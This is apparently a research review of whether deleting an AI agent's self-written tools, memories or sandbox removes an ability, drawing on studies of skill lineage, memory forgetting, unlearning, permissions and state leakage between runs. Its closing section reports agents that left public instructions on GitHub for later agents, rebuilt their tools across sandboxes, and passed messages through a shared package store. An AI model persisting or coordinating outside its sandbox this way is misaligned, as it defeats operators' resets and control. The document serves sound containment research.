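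The 11.4% probably makes the defense look more effective than it is. When the second component finds something suspicious, it either blocks the step or logs it and lets it continue. It blocked in 8.1% of cases and only logged in 45.6%, which would be about 13 and 73 of the 160. Those 13 blocks can't account for all 78 failed attacks. The cleanup may have stopped some of the others, but the benchmark also seems to count logged attacks as failed, even though logging doesn't stop anything. That would explain why exactly 22 attacks failed under an earlier version of the rules, which blocked about 13 cases and logged about nine. Shan and colleagues warn that the log-only decisions don't guarantee what a deployed system would prevent.

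The defense also has a cost for harmless work. It passed all 64 of the ordinary tasks. But on 128 borderline tasks, which look like restoring a skill but are innocent, the agent completed 95 with the defense, compared with 108 without one. These are jobs such as summarizing an archive or writing a new helper script. A more aggressive version completed only 24 and blocked 102. Shan and colleagues also adapted three defenses designed for other attacks on agents:

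| Defense | Removed skills rebuilt | Ordinary tasks passed | Borderline tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 84.4% |
| StruQ, which separates instructions from data | 100% | 0% | 81.3% |
| Task Shield, which checks each action against the user's goal | 0% | 0% | 80.6% |
| ClawGuard, which checks tool calls and registry changes | 45.5% | 100% | 78.5% |
| Earlier version of the *OBLIVION* rules | 75.0% | 98.4% | 75.0% |
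| *OBLIVION* | 11.4% | 100% | 74.2% |

Task Shield stopped every attack but also failed every ordinary task, because writing a harmless helper script can look like a departure from the user's goal.

Each attack case specifies the leftover material, the path and the destination in advance, so the 100% in the first row shows that the path works when followed. It doesn't estimate how often a working agent would rebuild a deleted tool. A live model, DeepSeek, wrote responses in part of the evaluation, but fixed programs did all the scoring. The benchmark also leaves out anything the model could write from its own knowledge, without leftovers.

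These limits weaken the evidence for the defense more than the evidence against simple deletion. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, note that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, whereas a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the old influence could become active again. By that standard, 88 working paths are more than enough to show that removing the registry entry doesn't suffice, while 78 failed attacks are much weaker evidence that the skill is gone.

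### Descendants of a bad tool

An operator could search every transcript and archive for the invoice tool's name. Tools derived from it are harder to find, because they may have the same mistake even if its name doesn't appear in them.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, give the most direct argument for why removing the source then fails. They studied an agent that works in rounds. After each round, it turns the record of its attempts into short written skills, and it does so with all its earlier skills in the prompt. If M is the library before round r, the new skills S are drawn from a process π that depends on M:

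S(r) ~ π( · | M(r−1))

A flaw in an old skill can therefore shape the new ones. Let desc(s) be the descendants of a bad skill s, meaning every skill that the agent wrote with s in its prompt, and let R be the agent's average success rate with a given library. Shang and colleagues argue that

R(M without s) < R(M without s and desc(s))

whenever at least one descendant has inherited the flaw. In words, deleting the bad skill alone leaves the agent worse off than deleting it with its whole lineage.

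The conclusion is plausible, but the stated condition doesn't quite prove it. A lineage can also include good skills, and losing them might do more harm than keeping one flawed descendant. The definition is also very broad when a system shows the agent its entire library, because every skill from later rounds then counts as a descendant of every earlier one.

For the experiment, the agent learned from 50 Terminal-Bench tasks over five rounds, with three attempts at each task. Nothing stopped a new skill from entering the library. The agent improved for three rounds and then lost most of the gain:

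| Library | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Three hand-written skills | 46% |
| Round 1, 35 skills | 48% |
| Round 3, 105 skills | 62.3% |
| Round 5, 179 skills | 50.0% |
| Round 5 after removing eight harmful source skills | 51.7% |
| Round 5 after removing those skills and their full lineage | 56.7% |

Removing the eight source skills recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points that the agent had lost since round 3, or about 14%. Shang and colleagues also give this share as 17%, which comes from rounded figures. Removing the full lineage recovered 6.7 points, leaving 5.6 points lost. This removal relied on perfect knowledge of which skills came from which, and Shang and colleagues note that existing skill libraries don't record this.

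In one case, the agent wrote a flawed skill for resolving Git conflicts in round 3. In round 4, it used that skill when writing two more, one for merging branches and one for rebasing them. After the researchers deleted the first skill, the other two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks in a separate test set. Likewise, if the second tool in the invoice library contains its own copy of the faulty matching rule, it will keep pairing invoices with the wrong payments after the first tool is deleted.

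The exact percentages are weak evidence. With 50 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide, and a gain of 1.7 points is less than one task. Shang and colleagues rely on the rise and fall of the curve instead of any single comparison, which is fair for the claim that libraries can deteriorate. The curve doesn't help much with the size of the recovery, because the only evidence for that is the individual comparisons.

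They also call the damage irreversible and conclude that no later operation can restore the earlier state, which seems too strong. It may well be true for an operator who removes bad entries one at a time. But the skills are text files and the model itself didn't change, so restoring a saved copy of the round-3 library should bring the success rate back to around 62%. The operator would lose the 74 skills the library gained afterwards and would still have the flawed Git skill, which dates from round 3. For the invoice library, this is a reason to prefer rolling back to Sunday over deleting one entry.

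The tool itself can also be a descendant, when the agent learned it from an old record. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 80% of the policy violations triggered through skills persisted after the source records were deleted. Violations fell from ten of 25 tasks to eight, in a study that used one model and an approximate test for violations.

### Finding the descendants

Full cleanup needs a record of what the agent used when it wrote each item. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such a record, which covers summaries, saved results, written skills and executable procedures. When someone deletes an item, the system immediately withdraws everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. It then tries to rebuild the useful parts from material that doesn't depend on the deleted item, and restores only what passes a check.

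Zhao and colleagues compared this with six existing memory systems, none of which is designed to find the items that depend on a deleted one. After deletions, corrections and changes to outside tools, the six left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items usable, and more than 92% of the agent's later actions still relied on outdated information. With the new system, both figures were zero. This follows from the design, because if the record of dependencies is complete and the system withdraws everything on it, no affected item can remain in use. The experiments don't show what happens when the record has gaps, as an operator's record usually will.

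Rebuilding also saved fairly little after a deletion, and most of what depended on the deleted item was lost. The system restored 22.4% of the descendants it considered repairable on a benchmark of tool use, and 5.1% on a second benchmark. Trying to repair everything would have raised those figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%.

The size of a lineage depends on what counts as using an earlier item. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) examines this for facts in an agent's memory. In its example, a user tells an agent her new door code. The agent writes a summary of the day and a separate note with the code, and a week later writes a profile of the user from that summary. If she then asks the agent to forget her message, deleting the message leaves the note, the summary and the profile.

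Deleted text can also stay in storage. A database may mark the space as free without overwriting it, the search index may keep the embedding, and any backup made before the deletion still contains the text. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory system, copies the old text into a history table when it deletes a memory. In one trial with 60 user messages, mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, and six secrets remained in that table.

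Their main experiment used ten long conversations in which they had planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes. A language model with seven billion parameters wrote the agent's memories, and it copied 60 of the secrets word for word into some later memory. Ameur and colleagues then deleted the original messages in different ways and gave a simulated attacker every file and every current encryption key:

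| How the system forgot the messages | Secrets that left a usable trace, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| Encrypting each memory with its own key and destroying the key | 67 |
| Linked keys, counting only the likeliest sources as parents | 13 |
| Linked keys, counting everything the model saw as a parent | 0 |

The second method removes the leftovers in storage but leaves the copies that the model wrote. In the last two methods, the system computes each memory's encryption key from the keys of its parents, the items it came from. Destroying one key then makes every descendant unreadable, including those in old backups, without anyone having to find them first. When the system chose only the most likely parents, the topics of 13 secrets were exposed, because the model had sometimes used a message that the selection missed.

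The complete version is expensive. Suppose a user forgets a share p of all messages at random, and a memory depends on f of them. The memory survives only if none of its f messages is among those forgotten, which has a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

When an agent writes notes from four messages at a time, each note depends on an average of f = 3.8 messages. Forgetting 1% of messages then leaves about 0.99^3.8, or 96%, of its notes. An agent that summarizes whole sessions and also reads its older summaries had an average f of 181.5, and lost 73.0% of its memories. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of its answers, so the loss can be repaired if the original messages still exist.

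All of this evidence concerns facts rather than tools, so the 70 out of 71 figure is not an estimate for deleted tools. A method for matching invoices is harder to search for than a door code, because the agent can reword it or turn it into different code. A tool can also run, and the programs that have copied it may be outside the memory system. But the traces arise in the same way. An agent that reads its skill library while writing new skills has the same large f as one that summarizes whole sessions, and an operator who removes every possible descendant may lose most of the library.

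Deleting a tool's descendants along with it would be wasteful if most of them were fine. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think they often are. In each of 50 runs, an agent received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored yes-or-no conclusions that built on one another. The researchers then corrected the wrong facts and checked which conclusions had become false. With one of the two models they tested, about a quarter of the descendants (682 of 2,630) needed repair.

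If a conclusion holds when either A or B is true, and both were true at the time, correcting A doesn't change it. Chae and colleagues asked a language model to record only the items that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, its records covered about half of the descendants but included at least 95% of the wrong ones. A random selection with the same number of links included only about two-thirds of the wrong ones, so the model's choice of links mattered.

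This need not contradict Ameur and colleagues, because the two groups had different goals. Chae and colleagues wanted the remaining conclusions to be correct, while Ameur and colleagues wanted the original information to be gone, and a correct descendant can reveal it as well as a false one can. An operator who deletes a tool could have either goal. If the invoice tool is merely faulty, its descendants matter only where they repeat the fault, and a selective cleanup may be enough. If the operator wants the agent to stop matching invoices altogether, a descendant with the fault corrected is worse than a broken one because it matches them successfully.

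### Screening and quarantine

Shang and colleagues draw the conclusion that a library should check skills before saving them. In their system, each new skill first goes into a store that the agent can't see. It then has to pass three tests:

- a program checks that the file has the right format;
- the agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, and mustn't do worse with it;
- a language model reads the skill for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice.

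The system then tries the surviving skills together and makes a skill available only if it improves the combined result, since the advice in two good skills can conflict. With this screening, the success rate rose in every round and reached 72% with 37 skills. Leaving out the test on held-out tasks lowered it by ten points, more than any other omission.

The 72% is optimistic, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from the same tasks that the agent had learned from. On 25 separate test tasks, the same model scored 44% with the screened library and 32% with the hand-written skills. On 200 simpler command-line tasks, the screened library scored 69.0%, and even the unscreened one, which had done so much damage on the hard tasks, scored 65.5%, compared with 57.5% for the hand-written skills.

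The main weakness of the tests for containment is that they mostly measure performance. A tool that completes its tasks but also does something the operator would object to could pass the first two checks, leaving only the language model's reading to catch the problem. Screening also can't help when the tool is already in the library, as it is for the accounts department on Friday.

Mao and colleagues tested a defense that continues after a skill is saved. It keeps a lineage record of each skill's origin, revisions, earlier check results and what happened when the agent used it. A reviewing model reads a new skill together with this record and gives it a risk score. A second component may delete unsafe passages or narrow a rule that is too broad, but can't add anything. During later tasks, the system ranks riskier skills lower, and when a task ends in harm, it counts the harm against every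 skill the agent had retrieved.

A variant of the defense adds quarantine. Before replacing a skill with its repaired version, the system tests the repair on a few harmless tasks. If the repair fails, the system puts the original in quarantine, from which it can return. As evidence against a skill grows, the system first ranks it lower, then quarantines it and finally retires it. Mao and colleagues measured the results in the fresh session at the end of their task sequences, on one agent, OpenClaw, with two learning methods:

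| Protection | Tasks with harm | Useful work completed | Unsafe skill retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% | 35.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% | 30.7% |
| Full defense | 4.0% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Variant with quarantine | 5.3% | 52.0% | 11.3% |

Adding quarantine and the other checks recovered most of the useful work that the stricter version lost, with slightly more harm. The difference in harm is about two tasks in 150, so it could easily be chance. More surprisingly, the controls in the second row, which were not based on safety at all, removed most of the harm and improved the agent's work, apparently because many unsafe skills were also poor ones.

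A reversible hold is useful when an operator isn't sure that a tool is bad. In the invoice case, the operator could quarantine both tools on Friday, look into the wrong payments over the weekend and release the second tool on Monday if it turned out to be sound. But the lineage record here covers only a single skill and its revisions, and for a full cleanup the operator would also need to know which other skills the agent wrote while that one was in its prompt. Quarantine also keeps a complete copy of the skill. If the agent can open the quarantine folder with its ordinary file tools, that copy is a better source for rebuilding the tool than any transcript.

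## Can the agent write the deleted tool again?

Suppose the accounts department finds and deletes everything on Friday, including the invoice tool, its copies, the memory note, the second tool and the old transcripts. When new invoices arrive on Monday, the agent still runs on the model that wrote the tool. Voyager's model could redo most of its Minecraft tasks without the library, but more slowly. How much a deletion removes therefore depends on how much of the ability was in the saved file and how much the model can recreate when a task needs it.

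### An agent that starts over every time

*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that fixes bugs in software projects and loses its tools after every task. It begins each task with only a command line, and its prompt explains how to write a script and use it as a tool. After every step, a short message prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. Some of the scripts are general, such as an editor that reports whether an edit worked. Others suit a single bug, such as one that prints library catalog records in readable form. The paper mentions saving useful scripts as future work, so none of its results depend on tools kept from earlier tasks.

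They ran the agent on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, and compared it with mini-SWE-agent, the simple agent they had built it on, which doesn't have the tool-writing prompts:

| Model | Solved without tool writing | Solved with tool writing | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 | $0.05 |
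| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 | $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 | $0.48 |

With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 24 more problems when it could write tools, and each task cost $0.12 more. That is the difference between whole runs, including reading, testing and reminders, so it isn't the cost of writing the tools. A good tool can also save steps, which may be why runs with GPT-5 cost a cent less when the agent could write tools.

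For an operator, the 75.4% matters more than the gain, because it already reflects whatever the agent loses by starting over. When Xia and colleagues grouped the scripts by function, they found the agent kept writing tools for editing, viewing and searching files, with somewhat different code for different problems. Deleting a tool like that would achieve little, since the agent would write another the next time it needed one.

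Even the 24 problems may overstate what the tools themselves contributed. On a sample of 50 problems, the agent solved 62% without tool writing and 64% when only the opening prompt invited it to write tools. It solved 76% when the reminders also came after every step. Yet it wrote nearly as many tools without the reminders (2.92 per problem) as with them (3.28). Xia and colleagues think the reminders lead to tools that fit the problem better. The reminders may also help by making the agent stop to review its progress.

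How much an agent benefits from writing tools also depends on its model. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, fell from 44% to 14% on the same sample when it could write tools, because it misunderstood what they were for and often got stuck in a loop. The stronger models gained the most. Deleting a tool could therefore contain an agent while it runs on a weak model, but stop working when the operator upgrades the model.

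The experiment didn't include a version where the agent kept its tools, so it doesn't show how much a good library would have added. It also covers software repair, where models have had a lot of training and the most common tools are fairly generic.

### What a saved skill adds

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, office work and natural science. A program checks each result. Skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of agent and model.

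For three of those combinations, they also had the agents write their own skills. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it with the help of Anthropic's guide to writing skills, under orders not to solve the task itself. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills:

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
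| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills lowered the scores by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points. Taken at face value, this means an operator could improve the agent by deleting them.

However, this result is weaker evidence about the skills than it seems. Li and colleagues audited a small number of runs and found that the second session ignored the skills entirely in ten of the 12 that used Codex or Gemini CLI. With Claude Code, both sessions shared one run, and writing the skills sometimes used up the effort that the task needed. Missing runs also appear to count as failures, which could explain up to three points of Gemini's loss.

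Some skills were wrong. One told the agent to convert measurements from millimeters, which made its answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. Even that example isn't clear-cut, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept the millimeter reading too.

These agents also wrote their skills before doing the task. MUSE-Autoskill, which adds to its skills as it uses them, did score higher on the same benchmark with its skills than without them, so deleting them would lower its performance.

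Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, went further by letting an agent revise each skill repeatedly. The agent runs the current version, reads the record to find out why it failed, and drafts one or two revisions. It tests each revision and submits it to a reviewer that can't see the agent's reasoning. The agent then picks a version to continue from, within a limit of four revisions per skill. The instructions for this procedure are themselves a skill, which the agent had improved earlier in the same way. All of the following results come from 83 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-6 Luna running in Codex:

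| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written in one attempt | 42.9% |
| Written with Anthropic's guide | 48.0% |
| Revised with SkillEvolver, an earlier method | 54.5% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Revised with Skill∞ | 60.7% |

Deleting the revised skills would lower this agent's pass rate by about 15 points on average, but the loss would vary widely between tasks. On 33 of the 83 tasks, the agent passed at least 80% of its attempts without any skill, so deletion would make little difference. On another 19, the agent had never passed, either alone or with the curated skills, and the revised skills raised its pass rate to 30.5%. Deleting them would return that rate to zero, at least for a while.

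Tao and colleagues started each skill from a template with no guidance about the task, so their token counts are a fair estimate of what it takes to rebuild a skill from nothing. The average was 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens per skill. A company that runs agents all day could easily afford that again, and an agent that still had the old records would start further ahead. On a subset of tasks chosen because revision helped a lot, one revision raised the pass rate from 12.5% to 47.5%, and eight raised it to 82.5%. So the agent can regain part of a lost ability with a single revision, but needs more revisions to regain the rest.

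The agent also needs a reliable way to score its attempts, which may be harder to get than tokens. SkillsBench has a program that checks every answer, but in the invoice case, a wrong pairing may go unnoticed until a supplier complains. An agent that can't tell good versions from bad ones is closer to the second row of the table than to the last.

An operator who deletes only the invoice skill could also leave the improved revision procedure in place without realizing it, and the agent can use that procedure to build a replacement. The agent reached 60.7% with the improved procedure and 55.9% with the original. Improving it took as many tokens as building about 11 skills.

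### Which parts come back

An agent can rewrite some parts of a deleted tool more easily than others. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, measured how much of an expert's skill a model would write without seeing it. They gave each of six models a one-sentence topic and had it write ten skills. They then split the expert's skill into small items, such as a step or a command, and counted how many of the ten contained each item.

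Next, the models rewrote the expert skills 30 times in a row with no feedback. Items that appeared in all ten of a model's own skills survived 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for items that appeared in none. The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 14.6 points. Restoring the lost items that the model wouldn't have written recovered most of the drop, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items.

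These were expert skills, and rewriting a skill is different from deleting it, but the results suggest what an agent would lose if a tool it wrote were deleted. If the tool matched invoices, the agent would probably reproduce the general method, such as comparing amounts, dates and reference numbers, on its first attempt. But if it had learned from a user's correction that one supplier reuses its reference numbers every January, it would have to learn that again.

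When the agent writes the tool again, it may reproduce the fault. The new tool may well be sound if the wrong pairings arose because the agent misread one unusual file on Monday, but if they came from a shortcut that the model usually takes, the model will probably take it again.

### When the ability is in the weights

All of these experiments left the model unchanged. But a developer can also train a model on records of what agents did, and a transcript of a successful invoice run would make a convenient training example. Deleting the transcript after training does not remove what the model learned from it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, therefore list training queues among the places a full removal has to cover, along with logs, summaries and caches.

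Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or a particular ability, ideally without retraining it from the start. Cheng and Amiri (2025) applied it to tools in *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*. Their method, ToolDelete, starts with a model that has learned from examples how to use a set of tools. It trains the model to answer requests that involve a deleted tool as a version without tool training would. It also trains the model to keep using the other tools, and protects its general abilities by adjusting the weights according to the difference between two versions of the model.

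One of the models they tested was ToolAlpaca, which has seven billion parameters and learned from examples that other agents had generated. Cheng and Amiri removed 20% of its tools in several ways:

| Treatment | Score on the deleted tools |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| Blocking the tools through the prompt | 58.3 |
| Training again without the deleted tools | 38.5 |
| ToolDelete | 28.7 |

According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the score on the remaining tools barely moved, from 73.1 to 73.3, and general performance fell from 24.1 to 23.1. (Cheng and Amiri's own tables don't fully agree on the score for the remaining tools.)

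The third row is the most informative for an operator. A model that had never trained on the deleted tools still scored about half as well on them as the original, presumably because it could work out unfamiliar tools from its general knowledge of how tools work. Even perfectly removing the training examples would therefore leave a good part of the ability. ToolDelete pushed scores below that level, which suggests it taught the model to avoid those tools as well as to forget them.

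ToolDelete removes the ability to use particular existing tools, which is a narrower task than removing the ability to write tools. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) describes removing coding ability from a model by pruning, but the method works only when a dataset neatly captures the ability to be removed. The paper also leaves open whether pruning removes a model's knowledge of programming or only its handling of prompts that look like code.

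Invoice matching is worse suited to this than coding as a whole, because it consists of ordinary steps such as reading a file, comparing two numbers and updating a record. A model that could no longer write code for those steps would be little use to the accounts department.

### Relearning

An unlearned ability can also return. Researchers test for this by training the unlearned model on a small amount of related material and measuring how quickly the ability recovers. A fast recovery suggests that unlearning mostly hid the ability rather than removing it. Cheng and Amiri leave this test to future work, so ToolDelete's scores measure only how the model performed without further training.

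Results for other kinds of unlearning are mixed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said unlearning should survive small amounts of further training, but noted that methods were often not robust. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) presents a newer method that consistently slowed recovery of the unlearned ability, whether the model was trained on related material or trained specifically to undo the unlearning. Strong enough training still brought back part of the ability.

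A developer could supply that training by accident. If the agent keeps handling invoices and the developer keeps training the model on the agent's new records, the model may relearn what the unlearning removed. Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the removal tests after later training and other updates. That seems right, because a test run before an update can't detect what the model relearns from it.

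An agent may not need any training to recover what the model has lost. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, unlearned facts from small models, then gave the models access to tools such as web search. Higher scores mean that the answers revealed more of the removed material:

| Removed material | Before unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, no tools | After unlearning, with tools |
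|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Contents of books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |

For public figures, the unlearned model with tools revealed more than the original model had from memory. This is unsurprising, since anyone can look up those facts, and it doesn't measure how well an agent could recover a program. But general methods for matching invoices are also easy to find online, so unlearning them would do little to limit an agent with a web browser. Details that only this company knows would be harder to recover, if the operator had removed them from the agent's files.

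Chen, Liu and colleagues responded with a second stage of training, in which the model practiced with simulated tools. They rewarded it for declining to answer questions about the removed facts and penalized it for searching for them, even when the search didn't expose the answer. This lowered the score for public figures from 68.6 to 47.5, but also lowered the score on related facts that the model was supposed to keep, from 60.6 to 55.8. The model could still search the web, but had learned not to for these questions.

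### Permission and ability

Xu and colleagues distinguish between an agent's ability to use a tool and its permission to use it. Withdrawing permission can stop an agent from using a tool while leaving the ability intact. In the invoice case, the operator could withdraw the agent's access to the supplier records. The agent could still write a matching script, but the script couldn't change a record.

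Deleting a self-written tool from the library doesn't remove the model's ability to write it again or the agent's permission to do so. With Hermes Agent's default settings, the agent could save the replacement without anyone's approval.

Withdrawing permission has some practical advantages over unlearning. Software outside the model can enforce the restriction, and the operator can check it by having the agent try to change a test record. It also doesn't damage the model's other abilities, and the operator can restore permission later if the tool turns out to have been sound. But asking the model not to use a tool isn't enough. When Cheng and Amiri blocked tools through the prompt, the model kept more than three-quarters of its score on them.

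Which permission the operator withdraws also matters. Blocking the invoice tool by name achieves little if the agent still has a command line, which was all Live-SWE-agent needed to write its other tools. Taking away the command line would prevent much more, including most of such an agent's useful work. Withdrawing access to the supplier records is better, because it limits every script the agent might write.

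Even then, the restriction covers only the routes the operator controls. If the agent can still send email, it might send its faulty pairings to a colleague, who then enters them by hand.

An operator's permissions also don't apply when someone else runs the model. To address this problem, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained the model itself to avoid searching. They assumed that a developer releases a model and then has no control over how it is used, so whoever builds an agent with it chooses the tools and writes the prompts. An accounts department that runs its own agent can rely on permissions for its own records, but the model's developer can't count on every other company to set the same ones.

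## Does resetting the sandbox give a clean start?

An operator who deletes a tool has to find every copy of it. A reset makes that search unnecessary inside the sandbox because it replaces the whole environment. It removes scripts written through the shell, background jobs and running programs, including those that many checkpoints miss.

Resets are more thorough on some systems than on others. *OS-Omni* (2026) describes a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary computers and phones, with a different reset method for each of its five platforms. For example, the benchmark restores a Linux machine to a clean snapshot, while on Android it resets the state of the apps and the device. These resets are necessary because agents routinely change files, accounts, settings and application caches as they work.

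Other systems use "reset" more loosely. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, a developer can implement a reset by restoring a file system snapshot, clearing temporary folders, restarting services or recreating the state for one task. Clearing temporary folders is much weaker than starting a new machine. In the invoice case, it would leave the matching tool in place if the agent had saved it outside those folders.

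Even replacing the whole machine gives a clean start only if three conditions hold. The image has to be trustworthy and can't already contain the tool. The new sandbox can't have access to storage that the old one could write to, such as a shared cache or a mounted folder (a folder on the host machine that the sandbox can open). The system also has to start a new environment for the next task instead of reusing a running one. If the accounts agent saved its tool in a mounted folder on Monday, a new sandbox with the same folder mounted on Friday would still have access to the tool.

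### New containers, old skills

MUSE-Autoskill, the system that writes skills and tests them before saving them, shows how a reset can work properly and still leave the agent's tools alone. The agent runs scripts in sandboxes that have their own file systems. It uploads the files it needs, runs the code and downloads the results, and the system destroys the sandbox by the end of the session. Lin and colleagues keep everything else in a folder on the host machine:

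| What | Where | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| Running scripts and their working files | Sandbox | Destroyed |
| Skills | Skill library on the host | Offered to the agent in later tasks |
| Notes about each skill | Beside the skill | Shown when the agent loads the skill |
| General lessons | Long-term memory on the host | Available in later sessions |
| Conversation and log of actions | Session folder on the host | Kept, so that the agent can resume |

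Lin and colleagues write that destroying the sandbox prevents skill execution from affecting the host. That may be true of the script itself, but the agent can download the script's results and write notes about what happened, and both reach the host. Isolation also varies in strength, since the sandbox can be a Docker container, a managed service or just a local process.

The memory files are append-only, so the agent adds notes but never edits or deletes old ones. If it wrote on Monday that the invoice tool worked well, it could add a warning on Friday, but the original recommendation would remain. The saved session also contains the full conversation, including the original text of any passages the system later summarized to save space. An operator who deleted the skill and its notes could therefore still have Monday's matching method in a session folder.

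Lin and colleagues also tested how much this memory helps. They used 100 problems from SkillLearnBench, a benchmark with several versions of each task, and gave the agent skills written by people. In one condition, the agent started each problem without memory. In the other, it worked through the versions of a task in order and carried its notes forward. After each first attempt, it received feedback from an automatic checker and tried again in a new environment.

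| Condition | Solved at first attempt | Solved after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 48% | 60% |
| With memory | 64% | 74% |

Each problem ran in an isolated container in both conditions, so the 16-point gain on first attempts came from files stored outside the containers. The agent with memory did slightly better before feedback than the agent without memory did after it. But each problem ran only once per condition, and the notes may have included lessons from the checker's feedback on earlier versions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

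To remove an ability, an operator would therefore have to clear or restore the host folder as well as the sandbox. The same applies to the agents that Mao and colleagues tested, whose harmful skills also outlasted their containers.

### Leaks between runs

In MUSE-Autoskill, the operator can at least look up what persists. State leakage is harder to notice because the operator expects each run to start clean. Much of the evidence comes from people who test agents, since leftovers from one run can distort the score of the next. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes a check that testers have fully cleared leftover data and state between runs. *SWE-Residual* (2026) deliberately uses 198 states that earlier coding agents left behind on 111 tasks. Some of these states include programs that are still running.

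Data can leak from one run to the next when a provider reuses a running machine to save time. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes this practice in AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs customers' code in small virtual machines. For each request, Lambda first looks for a machine already running the same version of the same function. Reusing one typically adds less than 10 milliseconds, while loading and preparing the code on a new one can take up to a minute. Each request looks like a separate run to the customer, but anything an earlier request left in the machine's memory may still be there. An operator who runs an agent on a service like this needs to know whether each new run gets a new machine.

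Work left unfinished by an earlier run can also undo a reset. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed actions in pairs of runs. The first run sent a local service a request to change a value, then ended as soon as the service acknowledged the request. The service made the change 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later. Meanwhile, the second run began with fresh task files and set the value it needed.

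When both runs used the same stored value, the first run's change affected the second run's score in all 150 pairs with a delay. In the 50 pairs without a delay, the second run overwrote the earlier change. The problem disappeared in all 200 pairs when each run had its own storage area. It also disappeared when the testers waited for the first change to finish, restored the starting value and checked it before beginning the second run.

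Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays to produce this effect, so the figures aren't an estimate of how often it happens in practice. But they show that the order of the steps matters. If the accounts agent has queued an update to a supplier record, and the operator restores the records before the update arrives, the update will overwrite the restored entry. Destroying the sandbox won't prevent this if the queue is on another server.

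They also reviewed the public documentation for ten agent benchmarks. Eight clearly described how they reset state or why they kept it. None fully explained what happened to unfinished operations, although two didn't need to, because their simulated tools finish each change before returning. Only three provided full evidence that their runs were separate. The other seven described some cleanup or fresh setup, but didn't fully explain what it covered or how anyone checked that it worked. One person did the review, and the benchmarks may have safeguards that their public documents don't mention.

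One of the three was τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks that involve a database. Its runs may well be separate, but *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) found that its scoring step can leave the database in a misleading state. To work out the correct result, τ-bench resets the database and runs a reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version.

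This doesn't affect τ-bench's own score, because the benchmark records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's software scored each run again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the correct answer. It recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 runs. Replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database gave 2,883 passes, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent came first.

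An operator could make a similar mistake by resetting the accounts database and then inspecting it to find out what the agent had done. The clean records would show that the reset had worked, but not which suppliers the agent had changed or whether it had sent those changes anywhere else.

### Sharing outside the sandbox

Agents can also leave material for later runs on services that a reset doesn't cover. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a case of this in July 2026 while testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge. It had given the agents internet access and turned off some of the model developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent posted public instructions on GitHub for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

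No agent broke out of its sandbox, so replacing the virtual machines between runs would not have removed this material. AISI found unsanctioned actions of some kind in ten of 122 runs, almost all by one model and under unusually permissive conditions. The incident is good evidence that agents can pass material on this way, but it doesn't show how often they would in ordinary use.

OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face both described another similar incident in 2026, which Casheekar and Tangirala also mention, in which an agent used public services and rebuilt its self-written tools across short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI also reported that agents in its test environment had earlier communicated with one another through a shared package store, a server that supplies software to sandboxes.

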